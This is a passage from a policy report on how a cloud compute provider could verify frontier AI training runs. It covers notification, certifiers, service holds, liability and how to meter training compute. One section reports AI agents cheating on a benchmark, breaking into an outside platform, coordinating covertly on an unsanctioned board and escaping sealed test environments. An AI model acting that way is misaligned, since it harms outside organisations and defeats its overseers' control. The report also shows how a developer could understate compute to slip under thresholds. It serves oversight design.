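A false declaration is a more likely problem. Larkfield could tell Tarn that it will train five models of 3 × 10^25 FLOP each, none of them covered by the law, and nothing in the file would show otherwise. Egan and Heim propose continuing to count a customer's compute, with warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and ending access at 100% if the customer has not been through the full checks. For this cluster, the warnings would come on days 36 and 58, and the cut-off on day 72.

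The warnings would also flag honest customers. Egan and Heim note that total compute use during development can be two to four times that of the training run itself, because developers try things that fail. A company with a training run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP could therefore cross 10^26 on Tarn's meter without having to notify anyone. A warning should lead to a discussion with the customer, and the law would have to specify what evidence resolves it.

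Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, expects regulators to require notification first, then a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually approval before a run can start. The assessment might be a "safety case", a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those that operators of nuclear power stations submit. If approval were required, Tarn would still match a reference number to an order, but the number would now mean that the regulator had agreed to the run, and the wait before a run would be much longer. Belfield thought the burden modest because companies plan these runs long in advance and carry out only one or two a year. That reasoning suits a single large run better than a model whose developer changes the weights almost every week, which is how Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial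 Intelligence*, describes current practice.

### Testing before release is too late for some harms

Requiring a test certificate only just before a model's public release would miss harm the model does while the developer is using it internally. In July 2026, OpenAI's internal agents (models working on their own through many steps) hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 joined the attack. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general calls the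 break-in one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* (2026).

The harm came from a test in which the company was using its own agents, so a check at release could not have prevented it. Anthropic has similarly disclosed that Claude models escaped from cybersecurity test environments that were supposed to be sealed and got into the systems of outside organisations. A law that required more testing but let the developer set the conditions might well lead to more of these accidents. Larkfield's test plan should therefore cover containment (which networks the model can reach, who is watching, and who can stop it) as well as the tasks, the testers, and the results that would halt the run.

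Two of the set points are at 5 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP because Tarn meters computation and can therefore check when a run reaches them. But a clean result on day 36 is only weak evidence about the finished model, which may gain its most worrying abilities late in training. The most important point after July 2026 is just before wide internal use, which Tarn can't anticipate because it doesn't know which model its chips are running. The developer would have to be responsible for that point, and Tarn would check only that a confirmation had arrived by the declared date.

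Testing during development is practical. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, OpenAI reported giving outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. METR has tried a schedule that isn't tied to releases. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it examined the most capable internal models that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had during a single month. Such a schedule probably suits internal use better, because a developer can use a model internally for months without a release to trigger a test.

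Tarn should not receive the test plan. It needs only the certifier's confirmation and the dates, and the plan could be valuable to any provider with its own AI division.

### How much Tarn should have to judge

Under the lightest version of the duty, Tarn would only have to confirm that the regulator had a notice before providing the chips. Larkfield could then test badly, or skip testing, without Tarn knowing. This version would still have some value, because a developer that wanted to train in secret would have to deceive its provider or need it to break the law too.

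A certificate check is more demanding. Tarn would look up whether an authorised body had issued a certificate for this developer and model, and whether the certificate was still valid. Tarn would rely entirely on the certifier to establish that a test took place and, if the certifier's criteria extend that far, that the test was sound and its result acceptable.

Tarn may learn very little from a certificate, even a genuine one. In June 2026 METR ran its standard set of software tasks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to the final checkpoint and to a version without the usual safeguards. METR (2026) reported that the result depended heavily on how it chose to process the data. A certificate recording only that a competent evaluator had run a recognised test on the right model would not have shown that the result was unreliable.

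The most demanding version of the duty would have Tarn judge the tests itself, though even specialists disagree about them. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many "scheming" evaluations, which look for models that secretly work against their users, for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* (2025) describes the dispute that followed, in which a Cambridge researcher said AI evaluation was "in disarray". Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, told NPR for *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to get results that mean much outside the settings tested. A cloud company is not going to resolve these problems. Tarn would also have a financial interest in its decision, since it would lose the rent if it refused Larkfield, and delaying Larkfield may help Tarn's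 own models.

The certificate check seems to be the most a law could reasonably require of a provider, and it is only as reliable as the certifier.

### Who could issue the certificate

**The developer.** Larkfield knows its model better than anyone and has complete access to it, but it also wants to release the model. Safety practice is uneven across the industry. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. If developers issued their own certificates, Tarn would have to treat a certificate from the worst tester the same as one from the best. Self-certification would at least produce a signed statement that a prosecutor could use later.

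A government institute could do the testing. OpenAI has worked with both the British and American institutes on testing before release. An institute doesn't depend on developers' fees, can use classified knowledge about weapons, and could have a legal right of access, which Belfield thinks might need to include the model's weights. Its weaknesses are low pay, queues and politics. Larkfield's 40,000 chips would wait while a small institute worked through its backlog, and a government eager to have the model for its army would not judge it neutrally.

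Ball proposes that a government commission license several private organisations, each with its own technical standards, to certify developers and audit them every year. Certification would be voluntary. It would protect a developer from tort claims (lawsuits for injury or damage) over other people's misuse of its models. To keep the certifiers independent, Ball suggests making their staff sell any shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from their boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background.

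He also answers the worry that developers will choose the most lenient certifier. If the commission revokes a negligent certifier's licence, all of its clients lose their legal protection, so a careful developer has good reason to avoid a lax certifier.

Combining this scheme with a duty on Tarn would change it in ways Ball did not intend. Certification would stop being voluntary for anyone who rents a large cluster. Revoking a certifier's licence would also become much more disruptive. If Larkfield's certifier lost its licence on day 50, providers might have to stop every large run it had certified, all on the same day. A grace period would solve that but weaken the deterrent.

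Ball would also certify the company and its practices rather than individual models, because models change too fast. Tarn could then simply check one annual entry in a register, but the entry would not show that anybody had tested the model that finished training on day 87. Ball considers compute governance unsuitable as a general basis for domestic oversight, but he objects mainly to monitoring built into chips, which he regards as a security hole and possibly a tool of surveillance. Looking up a certificate requires no such monitoring.

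**Embedded evaluators.** In autumn 2026 developers began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic named Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, as its first embedded evaluator, and said in October that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert the controls on them. METR is examining OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, is reporting mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Transluce's work comes closest to checking whether a developer's tests are any good. It has six weeks to review OpenAI's alignment evaluations,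 according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (2026).

These evaluators can see more than earlier outside testers, including training data and checkpoints. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the team and can choose which staff they meet. A critic told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomed the pilots in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but observed that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. A certifier would have to check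 something very similar.

Developers' contracts can also bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without consent, as Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found. To judge the risk, readers may need the same information that a company regards as a trade secret. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo has obtained a useful concession that allows it to explain publicly what it could not examine and how redactions affect its conclusions.

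Financial ties between evaluators and developers are another concern. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, although a group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The developers have discussed barring an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would protect secrets, but because the nonprofit evaluators are small, it could soon leave Larkfield with nobody to hire.

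Licensed bodies working inside developers might combine the merits of both arrangements. The law would have to give them fixed criteria, a right to withhold the certificate, and control over their own staffing. Each certificate should also state whether the body applied independent methods or confirmed how the developer carried out its own assessment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes this distinction, and the two kinds of work give Tarn's regulator quite different degrees of assurance.

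### Holding the chips, or refusing them

On day 110, the register shows no certificate for Larkfield's model. The certifier may have a backlog, Larkfield may have skipped a test, a test may have found something alarming, or someone may have mistyped the model's reference number. Tarn can't tell which from the register, so it should start with a mild response, asking Larkfield and the certifier what happened and supplying no more chips in the meantime.

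If the answer is unsatisfactory, Tarn can impose a temporary hold. Heim and colleagues compare this to a bank flagging a transaction for review. A hold during training need not destroy any work, because Larkfield can save a checkpoint and resume from it later. But at an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the cluster costs $1.9 million a day, so a ten-day hold caused by a typing error would cost about $19 million.

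If Tarn refuses, it ends the service and reports the refusal to the regulator. Refusal is a strong measure before or during training but much weaker afterwards, because Larkfield can copy the finished weights to another provider, and running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Refusal at release would therefore work only if other providers consulted the same register. Since Tarn can't block one model alone, a complete cut-off could also interrupt older, certified models that hospitals or banks depend on. Withholding only new capacity avoids most of that damage.

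Developers can evidently tolerate some delay. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, quotes testimony by Zico Kolter that OpenAI's safety committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and reports that the committee met no pushback. However, those requests came from people inside the company who could see the evidence, while Tarn would be acting on a blank field.

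That makes appeals important. Heim and colleagues call for a process of appeal and corrective action but do not design one. A workable rule might require Tarn to give written reasons on the day it imposes a hold, and the regulator to confirm or lift the hold within, say, three working days. If the regulator did not decide in time, the hold would lapse. Larkfield could challenge a confirmed hold in court.

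Someone must also bear the loss from a wrongful hold. Tarn will hesitate to stop anybody if it has to pay, but it has little reason to check before acting if it never does. One compromise would make Tarn pay only when it ignored the register or the regulator's instructions, and make the public pay when the register was wrong.

### What Tarn is liable for

Now suppose that the register showed a certificate, Tarn continued service, and the certificate turned out to be fraudulent.

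Under a *knowledge* standard, as in American export law, Tarn would have little reason to look closely unless the law also presumed knowledge when questions went unanswered. Under *reasonable diligence*, the court would ask whether Tarn had consulted the register, compared the names and dates, and followed up anything odd, as a careful provider would have done. Under *strict liability*, Tarn would be liable however careful it had been.

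The case for strict liability is weak here because Tarn cannot see the tests and so is mostly not well placed to prevent the harm. Ball warns that American product law moved toward strict liability in the 1960s, and that by the 1980s makers of vaccines and aircraft, day-care centres and even town governments were struggling to get or afford insurance. He is arguing for a liability shield, so he has reason to stress that history, but the danger for compute is real. Only a few companies can host a run like Larkfield's, and if two of them turned away uninsurable customers, smaller developers would have no host. Belfield would make sanctions on both developers and data centres depend on how culpable they were, which is close to the diligence standard.

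A safe harbour would make that standard more predictable. Tarn would be protected if it had checked the register at each set point, kept records, and asked about any mismatch. It would lose that protection if it had ignored signs of fraud. Developers similarly lose the protection of Ball's safe harbour if they act with recklessness, deceit or gross negligence. Ball's version also leaves developers liable for harm from their own internal use of a model, including one that escapes from a test environment, so it would not have protected OpenAI in July 2026.

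The drawback is that companies tend to do only what a safe harbour requires, as banks have done for fifty years.

### What happened when banks had to check their customers

The American Bank Secrecy Act began to require reports of large cash transactions in the early 1970s. Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce the requirement for more than a decade and few banks complied. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and both reporting and evasion rose sharply. Customers who knew that the law covered cash transactions above $10,000 in a day split their money into smaller deposits, a practice called structuring, which Congress later made a crime. A developer can try to evade a verification duty in the same way, by splitting its training among several providers.

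Egan and Heim cite an industry estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. The estimated US spending is about 180 times the 2024 federal budget for FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that collects and analyses the reports, which was $229 million.

How much laundering the checks catch is harder to establish. In *Estimating Illicit Financial Flows* (2011), the UN Office on Drugs and Crime estimated that authorities seize well below 1% of laundered criminal money, and probably around 0.2%. That figure leaves out crimes the checks deter and prosecutions the records make possible, and no one has measured those well.

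The evidence on over-reporting is clearer. Banks report when in doubt because they may face a large fine for failing to report a criminal but usually pay nothing for reporting an innocent customer. The economist Előd Takáts showed in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) that higher fines can increase this defensive reporting so much that investigators learn less, because the useful reports become harder to find. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018) and found that law enforcement followed up on a median of 4% of their suspicious-activity reports. Investigators presumably use more than that, since they also search the database without contacting the bank.

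Compute providers would probably have far fewer customers to screen closely than banks, which screen millions. Egan and Heim expected a threshold at the level of the largest models to affect only a handful of customers, with most falling either far below the line or clearly above it. With forty such customers, a regulator could read every report. Instead of over-reporting, Tarn would more likely protect itself by holding service whenever a document was late or by declining developers it had never heard of. Fines for missed violations would encourage this, just as they encouraged banks to over-report, unless wrongful holds also had consequences for Tarn.

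### Who checks Tarn

Tarn earns money from every day that Larkfield trains, so somebody has to oversee Tarn. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) compares controls on compute to taxation. An employer withholds payroll tax before paying the worker, and the tax agency audits the accounts afterwards. Tarn would be in the employer's position, and the regulator would need its own auditors.

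Egan and Heim propose that a new unit in the Commerce Department run the scheme. They worry that it would know far less than the companies it supervised, and that those companies might come to steer its decisions. Because weak enforcement undermined the early bank rules, they also propose spot checks, substantial penalties for deliberate breaches, and rewards for employees who report violations. Heim and colleagues raise the possibility of licensing providers, as some countries do with water companies, and of keeping a registry of advanced chips, which would reveal undeclared clusters. Belfield proposes that auditors of the largest data centres receive regular anonymised usage reports and eventually send inspectors.

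Much of this supervision could be the routine work of comparing records. The regulator holds the notices, the certifiers hold the certificates, and Tarn holds records of who used how many chips on which dates. The regulator should visit any large customer that appears only in Tarn's records. It could also occasionally place a fake order with an expired certificate to see whether Tarn supplies the chips.

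## Measuring how much computation a customer has used

Larkfield's testing dates are based on the assumption that its chips run at 40% of their peak speed. At 30%, the run would reach 5 × 10^25 FLOP around day 48 instead of day 36, and Tarn would be asking for the first test results twelve days early. Near a legal threshold, an error like this can decide whether a developer has to test at all. No instrument displays the total for a run, so somebody has to estimate it from either the hardware or the model, and the provider has only some of the numbers needed for either method.

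### The hardware method and the parameter method

The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the seconds they ran. The provider knows how many chips it rented out, their type and the rental period. The manufacturer publishes a peak speed for each number format (roughly, how many bits the chip uses to store a number), but the developer chooses the format. The developer also has the best figure for utilisation, because it can compare how much text its model processes each second with what the chips could handle in theory. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) put typical utilisation for language models between 20% and 60% in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

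The parameter method starts from the model:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. For each token, a model multiplies by each parameter and adds the result, which takes two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. The formula suits dense language models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large models have a "mixture of experts" design and use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those active parameters.

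The formula also leaves out most of the computation for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates the tokens in a passage to one another. This computation grows with the length of the passage, but the omission is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, Erben and colleagues compared the short formula's total of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP with 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed calculation. The formula's total was only about 6% lower, even though Meta had used passages of 131,000 tokens for about 5% of the training.

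Both inputs to the parameter method belong to the developer, which may well regard them as trade secrets, and a provider can't observe either from outside. But the developer can calculate the total computation before a run begins, so this method is the natural basis for advance notice to a regulator. The hardware method depends on a forecast of utilisation until the run is under way.

### A worked example

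Take an order for 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 days. An H100's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, derive this figure from the chip's design. It has 132 processing units, each of which can do 4,096 operations per clock cycle, and the relevant clock reaches 1.83 billion cycles per second. (Another clock on the same chip reaches 1.98 billion. Anyone who used that one by mistake would overstate the peak by 8%.) At 40% utilisation, the total is

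50,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

Training a dense model with 10^12 parameters on 2.5 × 10^13 tokens gives the same total, since 6 × 10^12 × 2.5 × 10^13 = 1.5 × 10^26. Figures from real training runs rarely agree this closely.

The provider can be sure of the 50,000 chips and the 90 days, but not of the 40% or the number format. The table shows how much computation the same order could amount to, in units of 10^26 FLOP.

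| Number format | 20% utilisation | 40% | 60% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.8 |
| Half of the operations in each format | 1.0 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 5.1 |
| 8-bit | 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.6 | 7.7 |

California's threshold is 1.0 on this scale. A 16-bit run would cross it at 26% utilisation, so a developer with inefficient software could stay below the threshold while using the same chips and paying the same bill as a developer that goes well above it.

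Utilisation can also change during a run. Pedersen and colleagues, all at Nvidia, describe a team that mistakenly left a debugging setting on while training a robot-control model on 256 H100s. The chips spent most of each step waiting, and turning the setting off raised utilisation by a factor of 2.5.

An H100's peak speed doubles to 1,978 × 10^12 FLOP/s when it works with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, because it can do twice as many of these simpler calculations per cycle. The gain is somewhat smaller in practice. Pedersen and colleagues measured 8-bit matrix multiplication on Nvidia's newer GB200 at about 1.8 times the speed of 16-bit.

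For a run that mixes formats, the right peak is a weighted harmonic mean:

effective peak = total operations ÷ sum of (operations in each format ÷ peak for that format)

A chip that does half its operations in each format spends longer on the 16-bit half, so its effective peak is about 1,319 × 10^12 FLOP/s, not the simple average of 1,484 × 10^12.

These calculations are easy to get wrong. In a footnote, Heim and colleagues estimated that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34% utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. At a peak of 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s per chip, that many H100s would perform 1.57 × 10^26 operations, and about 38,000 would be enough to reach 10^26. The estimate is correct only if the peak is about 630 × 10^12 FLOP/s. A provider that scrutinised only customers with at least 60,000 chips would therefore overlook one with 45,000, even though that customer could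 cross the threshold well within 90 days.

### What billing records can settle

Billing records are the most dependable evidence a provider has. Heim and colleagues judged that customers would find it very difficult or impossible to falsify the record of which machines they rented and for how long. But these records don't show what the chips were doing, so the provider can calculate only a maximum, which assumes full utilisation. For the 50,000-chip order, the maximum is 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP, or 7.7 × 10^26 if the provider can't rule out the use of 8-bit numbers. If the number format is known and real utilisation is between 20% and 60%, the maximum is between 1.7 and five times the true figure.

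Even this loose ceiling is enough to show that most customers cannot reach 10^26 FLOP. In 90 days, a customer would need about 13,000 H100s running at peak performance to reach it in 16-bit work, or about 6,500 in 8-bit work. The provider does not need to monitor the machines of a customer with fewer chips than that, unless the customer is also training somewhere else.

For larger customers, a law could presume that the ceiling is the true total unless the developer rebuts this with evidence of its utilisation or the size of its model. BIS places a similar burden on chip sellers whose customers won't answer questions. Asking the developer seems fair because it has the missing numbers. But some developers far below the threshold would have to disclose details of their work to prove that they are below it.

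The ceiling also includes everything else the customer did with the chips, such as failed experiments and safety tests. Attribution rules must specify which operations count toward a particular model.

### A misleading number on the dashboard

Data-centre software commonly displays a "GPU utilisation" figure, which is the share of time the chip was running any program, however little arithmetic it was doing. This figure is easily mistaken for the one the formula needs.

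Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, compared the dashboard figure with the share of peak speed that chips achieved by training small language models almost 3,000 times on six types of chip. The chips achieved about 1% of their peak speed when processing one passage of text at a time, and between 28% and 44% when processing 128 at once. As the number of passages increased, the dashboard figure on Nvidia's chips rose from 40–55% and levelled off near 90%, while on AMD's MI210 it stayed at 100%. A provider that put 90% into the formula would calculate that the 50,000-chip order had used 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than twice the true total.

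### Power and network traffic

Providers monitor power draw to keep their machines running properly, and a busy chip draws far more power than an idle one. Enskat and Wiesner predicted a chip's power draw from its true utilisation with an average error of around 10%. The error fell to about 1% once they accounted for the number format and the batch size (the number of passages the chip processes at once).

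A provider has to infer utilisation from power, which works much less well than the reverse. In the one-passage tests, utilisation fell below 1.3% while power stayed at about 60% of its level for the largest batches, because the chips were using their energy to move data. (Enskat and Wiesner tested single chips, none of them an H100, so their percentages may not carry over to a large cluster.) *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models* (2025), based on 116,646 readings from nine workloads, describes a machine's power draw as levelling off as computation becomes more intensive. Two runs could therefore draw nearly the same power while doing considerably different amounts of work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the energy used per operation on an Nvidia A100 varied about 25-fold, mostly with the number format, so power alone sets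 only a loose limit on the possible amount of computation.

Power readings are better evidence of how long chips were busy than of how much they calculated. The readings could confirm that a customer used its 50,000 chips for 90 days and did not leave half of them idle.

Network traffic helps the provider estimate another input, the number of chips in the run. Chips training the same model exchange data constantly. If only 30,000 of the 50,000 chips do so, the provider has reason to use 30,000 in the formula. Traffic entering and leaving the data centre can also suggest whether machines elsewhere took part. Heim and colleagues list data transfer among the measurements that could help estimate computation, but nobody seems to have published a test of how precise such an estimate would be.

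### Counters on the chips

The best evidence comes from counters built into the chips themselves. Nvidia's chips do nearly all of their AI arithmetic in tensor cores, circuits that specialise in multiplying grids of numbers. A counter records the share of clock cycles in which these circuits are active. The chip also reports its current clock speed, which it keeps adjusting to control heat and power. Pedersen and colleagues multiply the two:

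utilisation ≈ share of cycles with active tensor cores × (current clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

If the tensor cores are active in half of all cycles and the clock runs at 80% of its maximum, utilisation is about 40%. The provider doesn't need to see the customer's code or know anything about the model.

They first tested the method on thousands of isolated multiplications, where they knew exactly how much arithmetic each required. The raw estimate was usually a little high, because chips work in blocks of fixed size and fill the last block with zeros. After they corrected for this, the estimate was within two percentage points of the true utilisation in at least 95% of cases for every chip and format.

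The measurements were less consistent in real training. Across 608 jobs on H100s, the largest using 5,888 chips, the counters' utilisation figures differed from those reported by the developers' software by an average of 6.2 percentage points. Some of the disagreement came from errors in the software. In one 288-chip job, it reported a utilisation of 54%, while the counters gave 26%. The software had handled an unusual part of the model's design incorrectly and counted about three times as many operations as it should have. The corrected figure was 18%. When Pedersen and colleagues excluded 82 jobs with errors of this sort, the correlation between the two measures rose from 0.53 to 0.78.

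So a developer can accidentally get its own total wrong by a factor of three. The counters aren't exact either, since 26% is still well above 18%. They did better on big jobs, with an average disagreement below five percentage points at every job size of 768 chips or more.

For the order of 50,000 H100s, each percentage point of utilisation adds 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP over 90 days. An error of five points would change the total by 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 12%. The developer with 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP would still be clearly above California's threshold, but one with 1.1 × 10^26 might not be.

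Averaging over a long period improves the agreement between the counters and the software. Pedersen and colleagues followed a training effort on 6,144 GB200 chips for 711 hours. Moment-to-moment measurements agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.72, but the correlation rose to 0.98 when they averaged the measurements over each of the 174 jobs. A legal threshold concerns the total over weeks or months, so the short-term noise matters little.

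#### The missing number format

The counters record busy cycles, and a busy cycle contains more operations in some number formats than in others. In the GB200 jobs, the team normally mixed 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, but switched to 16-bit alone while looking for faults. The chips still did about as many operations per second, but utilisation rose because the 16-bit peak is lower. A provider multiplying the counter reading by one fixed peak would have recorded an increase in computation that never happened. On a GB200 the 4-bit peak is four times the 16-bit peak, so the estimate could be wrong by up to a factor of four.

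When several number formats share a chip and nobody can separate them, Erben and colleagues would assume the smallest one. This avoids underestimating the computation, but it would double the estimate for a run that used 16-bit throughout. The estimate would be much tighter if the developer declared the format, but that would mean relying on the developer again.

#### Whether the provider can read the counters

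Six compute providers told Heim and colleagues that they often collect this general kind of data to improve their services. But a provider that gives customers whole machines may not have its own software on them, and would need the customer's agreement to install it. Customers could also alter their workloads to distort the readings, though this would probably reduce performance.

Nvidia's results come from its own tests and show how well counters measure computation when users have no reason to hide it. A provider using other companies' chips would need to find equivalent counters and test them separately.

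### Checking a declared total

A regulator may have only a developer's declared total to start from. Erben and colleagues propose asking the developer for two totals, one from each method, and comparing them. Honest estimates normally agree within a factor of two. Under their proposal, a gap of more than a factor of ten would count as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. If anything looked doubtful, the regulator could ask for the inputs and an explanation.

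As a third check, the regulator could use energy consumption to estimate how many hours the chips ran. The EU's AI Act already requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. Fifty thousand H100s running at their rated maximum of 700 watts would use about 76 gigawatt-hours in 90 days, excluding cooling and other equipment. A developer that declared 8 gigawatt-hours for the same run would need to explain the difference.

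All three figures come from the developer, and Erben and colleagues concede that comparing them would not expose fraud. The developer in the worked example could make its training run appear to be below 10^26 FLOP by declaring the right number of parameters but only 1.5 × 10^13 tokens, which gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If it then declared the right number of chips and days but a utilisation of 23%, the two totals would agree. The 23% would look normal, since the 608 jobs on Nvidia's cluster averaged about 25%.

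The provider's records make it much harder for a developer to understate the computation used in a training run. The bills confirm how many chips the developer used and for how many days, so utilisation is the only hardware figure it can misstate. If it reports 23% and the counters show 40%, the difference is far larger than the usual error for a big job. The developer might reply that the extra computation went on experiments and testing, which could be true. To check, the provider would have to distinguish training from other work.

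Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method as the main one for regulators because it is simple, works with any training technique, and reveals little about the model's design. They would accept averages for the whole cluster instead of logs from every chip, because in a cluster of 100,000 chips some piece of hardware fails about every half hour and the individual logs would be unmanageable. They also want regulators to allow a margin of error. Based on evidence from Nvidia's clusters, about 15% might suit a provider that has counter readings and knows the number format. A provider working from bills and an assumed utilisation would need a factor of two.

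### Converting capacity triggers into time

A law can avoid most of these difficulties by counting the hardware a customer has access to, as BIS does in its November 2026 rule on remote access. The rule's threshold is 12 million TPP. American export regulations define a chip's TPP as its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it is processing. If the result varies by number format, the highest counts. An H100 has a TPP of 989 × 16 = 15,824. In 8-bit work the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP stays the same.

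An operator finds the aggregate by adding up the scores of all the chips concerned. At 15,824 per H100, it takes about 758 H100s to reach 12 million, which fits the figure of roughly 760 in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*. About 300 of the newer chips in Nvidia's GB200 systems would reach the same total. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that companies will need a reliable way to measure aggregate TPP across their entire customer base. That may be tedious where customers share machines, but it doesn't require estimating utilisation.

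TPP measures capacity, so it has to be combined with time before anyone can compare it with a threshold in FLOP:

days needed = threshold in FLOP ÷ (cluster's peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 86,400)

The table assumes H100s working in 16-bit numbers at 40% utilisation.

| Capacity | Number of H100s | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 million TPP | 760 | About a year | More than ten years |
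| The cluster in the worked example | 50,000 | 6 days | 59 days |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | 101,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 both used the figure in the last row, which is surprisingly high. The cluster in the worked example has only half that capacity, yet in two months it could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP, which both instruments used as a threshold for models. Even its 8-bit peak of 9.9 × 10^19 operations per second falls just short of the figure in the table. The order would not have required the cluster's owner to report it, and SB 1047 would have placed no duties on its operator.

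Erben and colleagues report that the largest training runs usually last two to four months, and that a run of more than a year is unlikely. To catch every 10^26 FLOP run of up to a year, a trigger would have to be set at about 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, or 8,000 H100s, assuming 40% utilisation. For the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, it would be about 800 H100s, which is close to the BIS figure.

Triggers that low would also cover many companies that rent chips to run finished models but never train a large one. A regulator could use capacity to decide which customers a provider must meter, and require testing only when the metered total approaches the threshold.

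## Deciding which computation counts, and how well it tracks risk

If Tarn metered Larkfield's whole 120-day order and the chips stayed busy, it would record about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP. Larkfield's training run accounts for 1.2 × 10^26 of that, and experiments and tests account for the rest. If the run had been a third smaller, at 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the model would have fallen below the fictional law's threshold, but Tarn could still have recorded the same total. A law that sets thresholds for models therefore also needs rules for attributing a customer's metered computation to each model.

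A metered total can also be too low. A developer may train on text that another model wrote, or start from parameters that another company trained. Tarn's records don't include the computation used to produce that text or those parameters, which may have happened years earlier on somebody else's chips.

### Two rules for counting

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. A recital in the AI Act (part of its explanatory preamble) extends this to methods intended to improve a model before deployment, such as pre-training (the long first stage on general data), fine-tuning, and the generation of synthetic data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generalize this, stating that a developer should count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities,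 with exceptions listed in an annex. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

The counting rules do not seem to have changed in 2026. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the July amendment of the AI Act did not change the timetable for the duties on general-purpose models. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 2026 but describes the same criteria. The later date may be when the guidelines were formally adopted. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explained that formal adoption would follow translation into all EU languages.

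Erben and colleagues, in their study for the Joint Research Centre, call their approach inclusion by default. In practice, they count a computation only if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. This is narrower than the name suggests, because a lot of computation that improves a model does neither.

They would also spare developers from tracking minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asks about them. A developer could therefore apparently report 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for a model whose true total is 1.2 × 10^25.

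### The hard cases

#### Failed and exploratory runs

The European Commission leaves out computation that improves a model only through lessons people learned from it, such as exploratory research. Erben and colleagues also exclude discarded branches, which they regard as contributing to the field in general. These exclusions are harder to apply in the middle of a run. Suppose a developer notices a fault, returns to a checkpoint from a week earlier and resumes. Under both rules, the work before the checkpoint should count because it shaped the final parameters, but the lost week should not. However, Tarn would see only that the chips were busy throughout.

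#### Synthetic data

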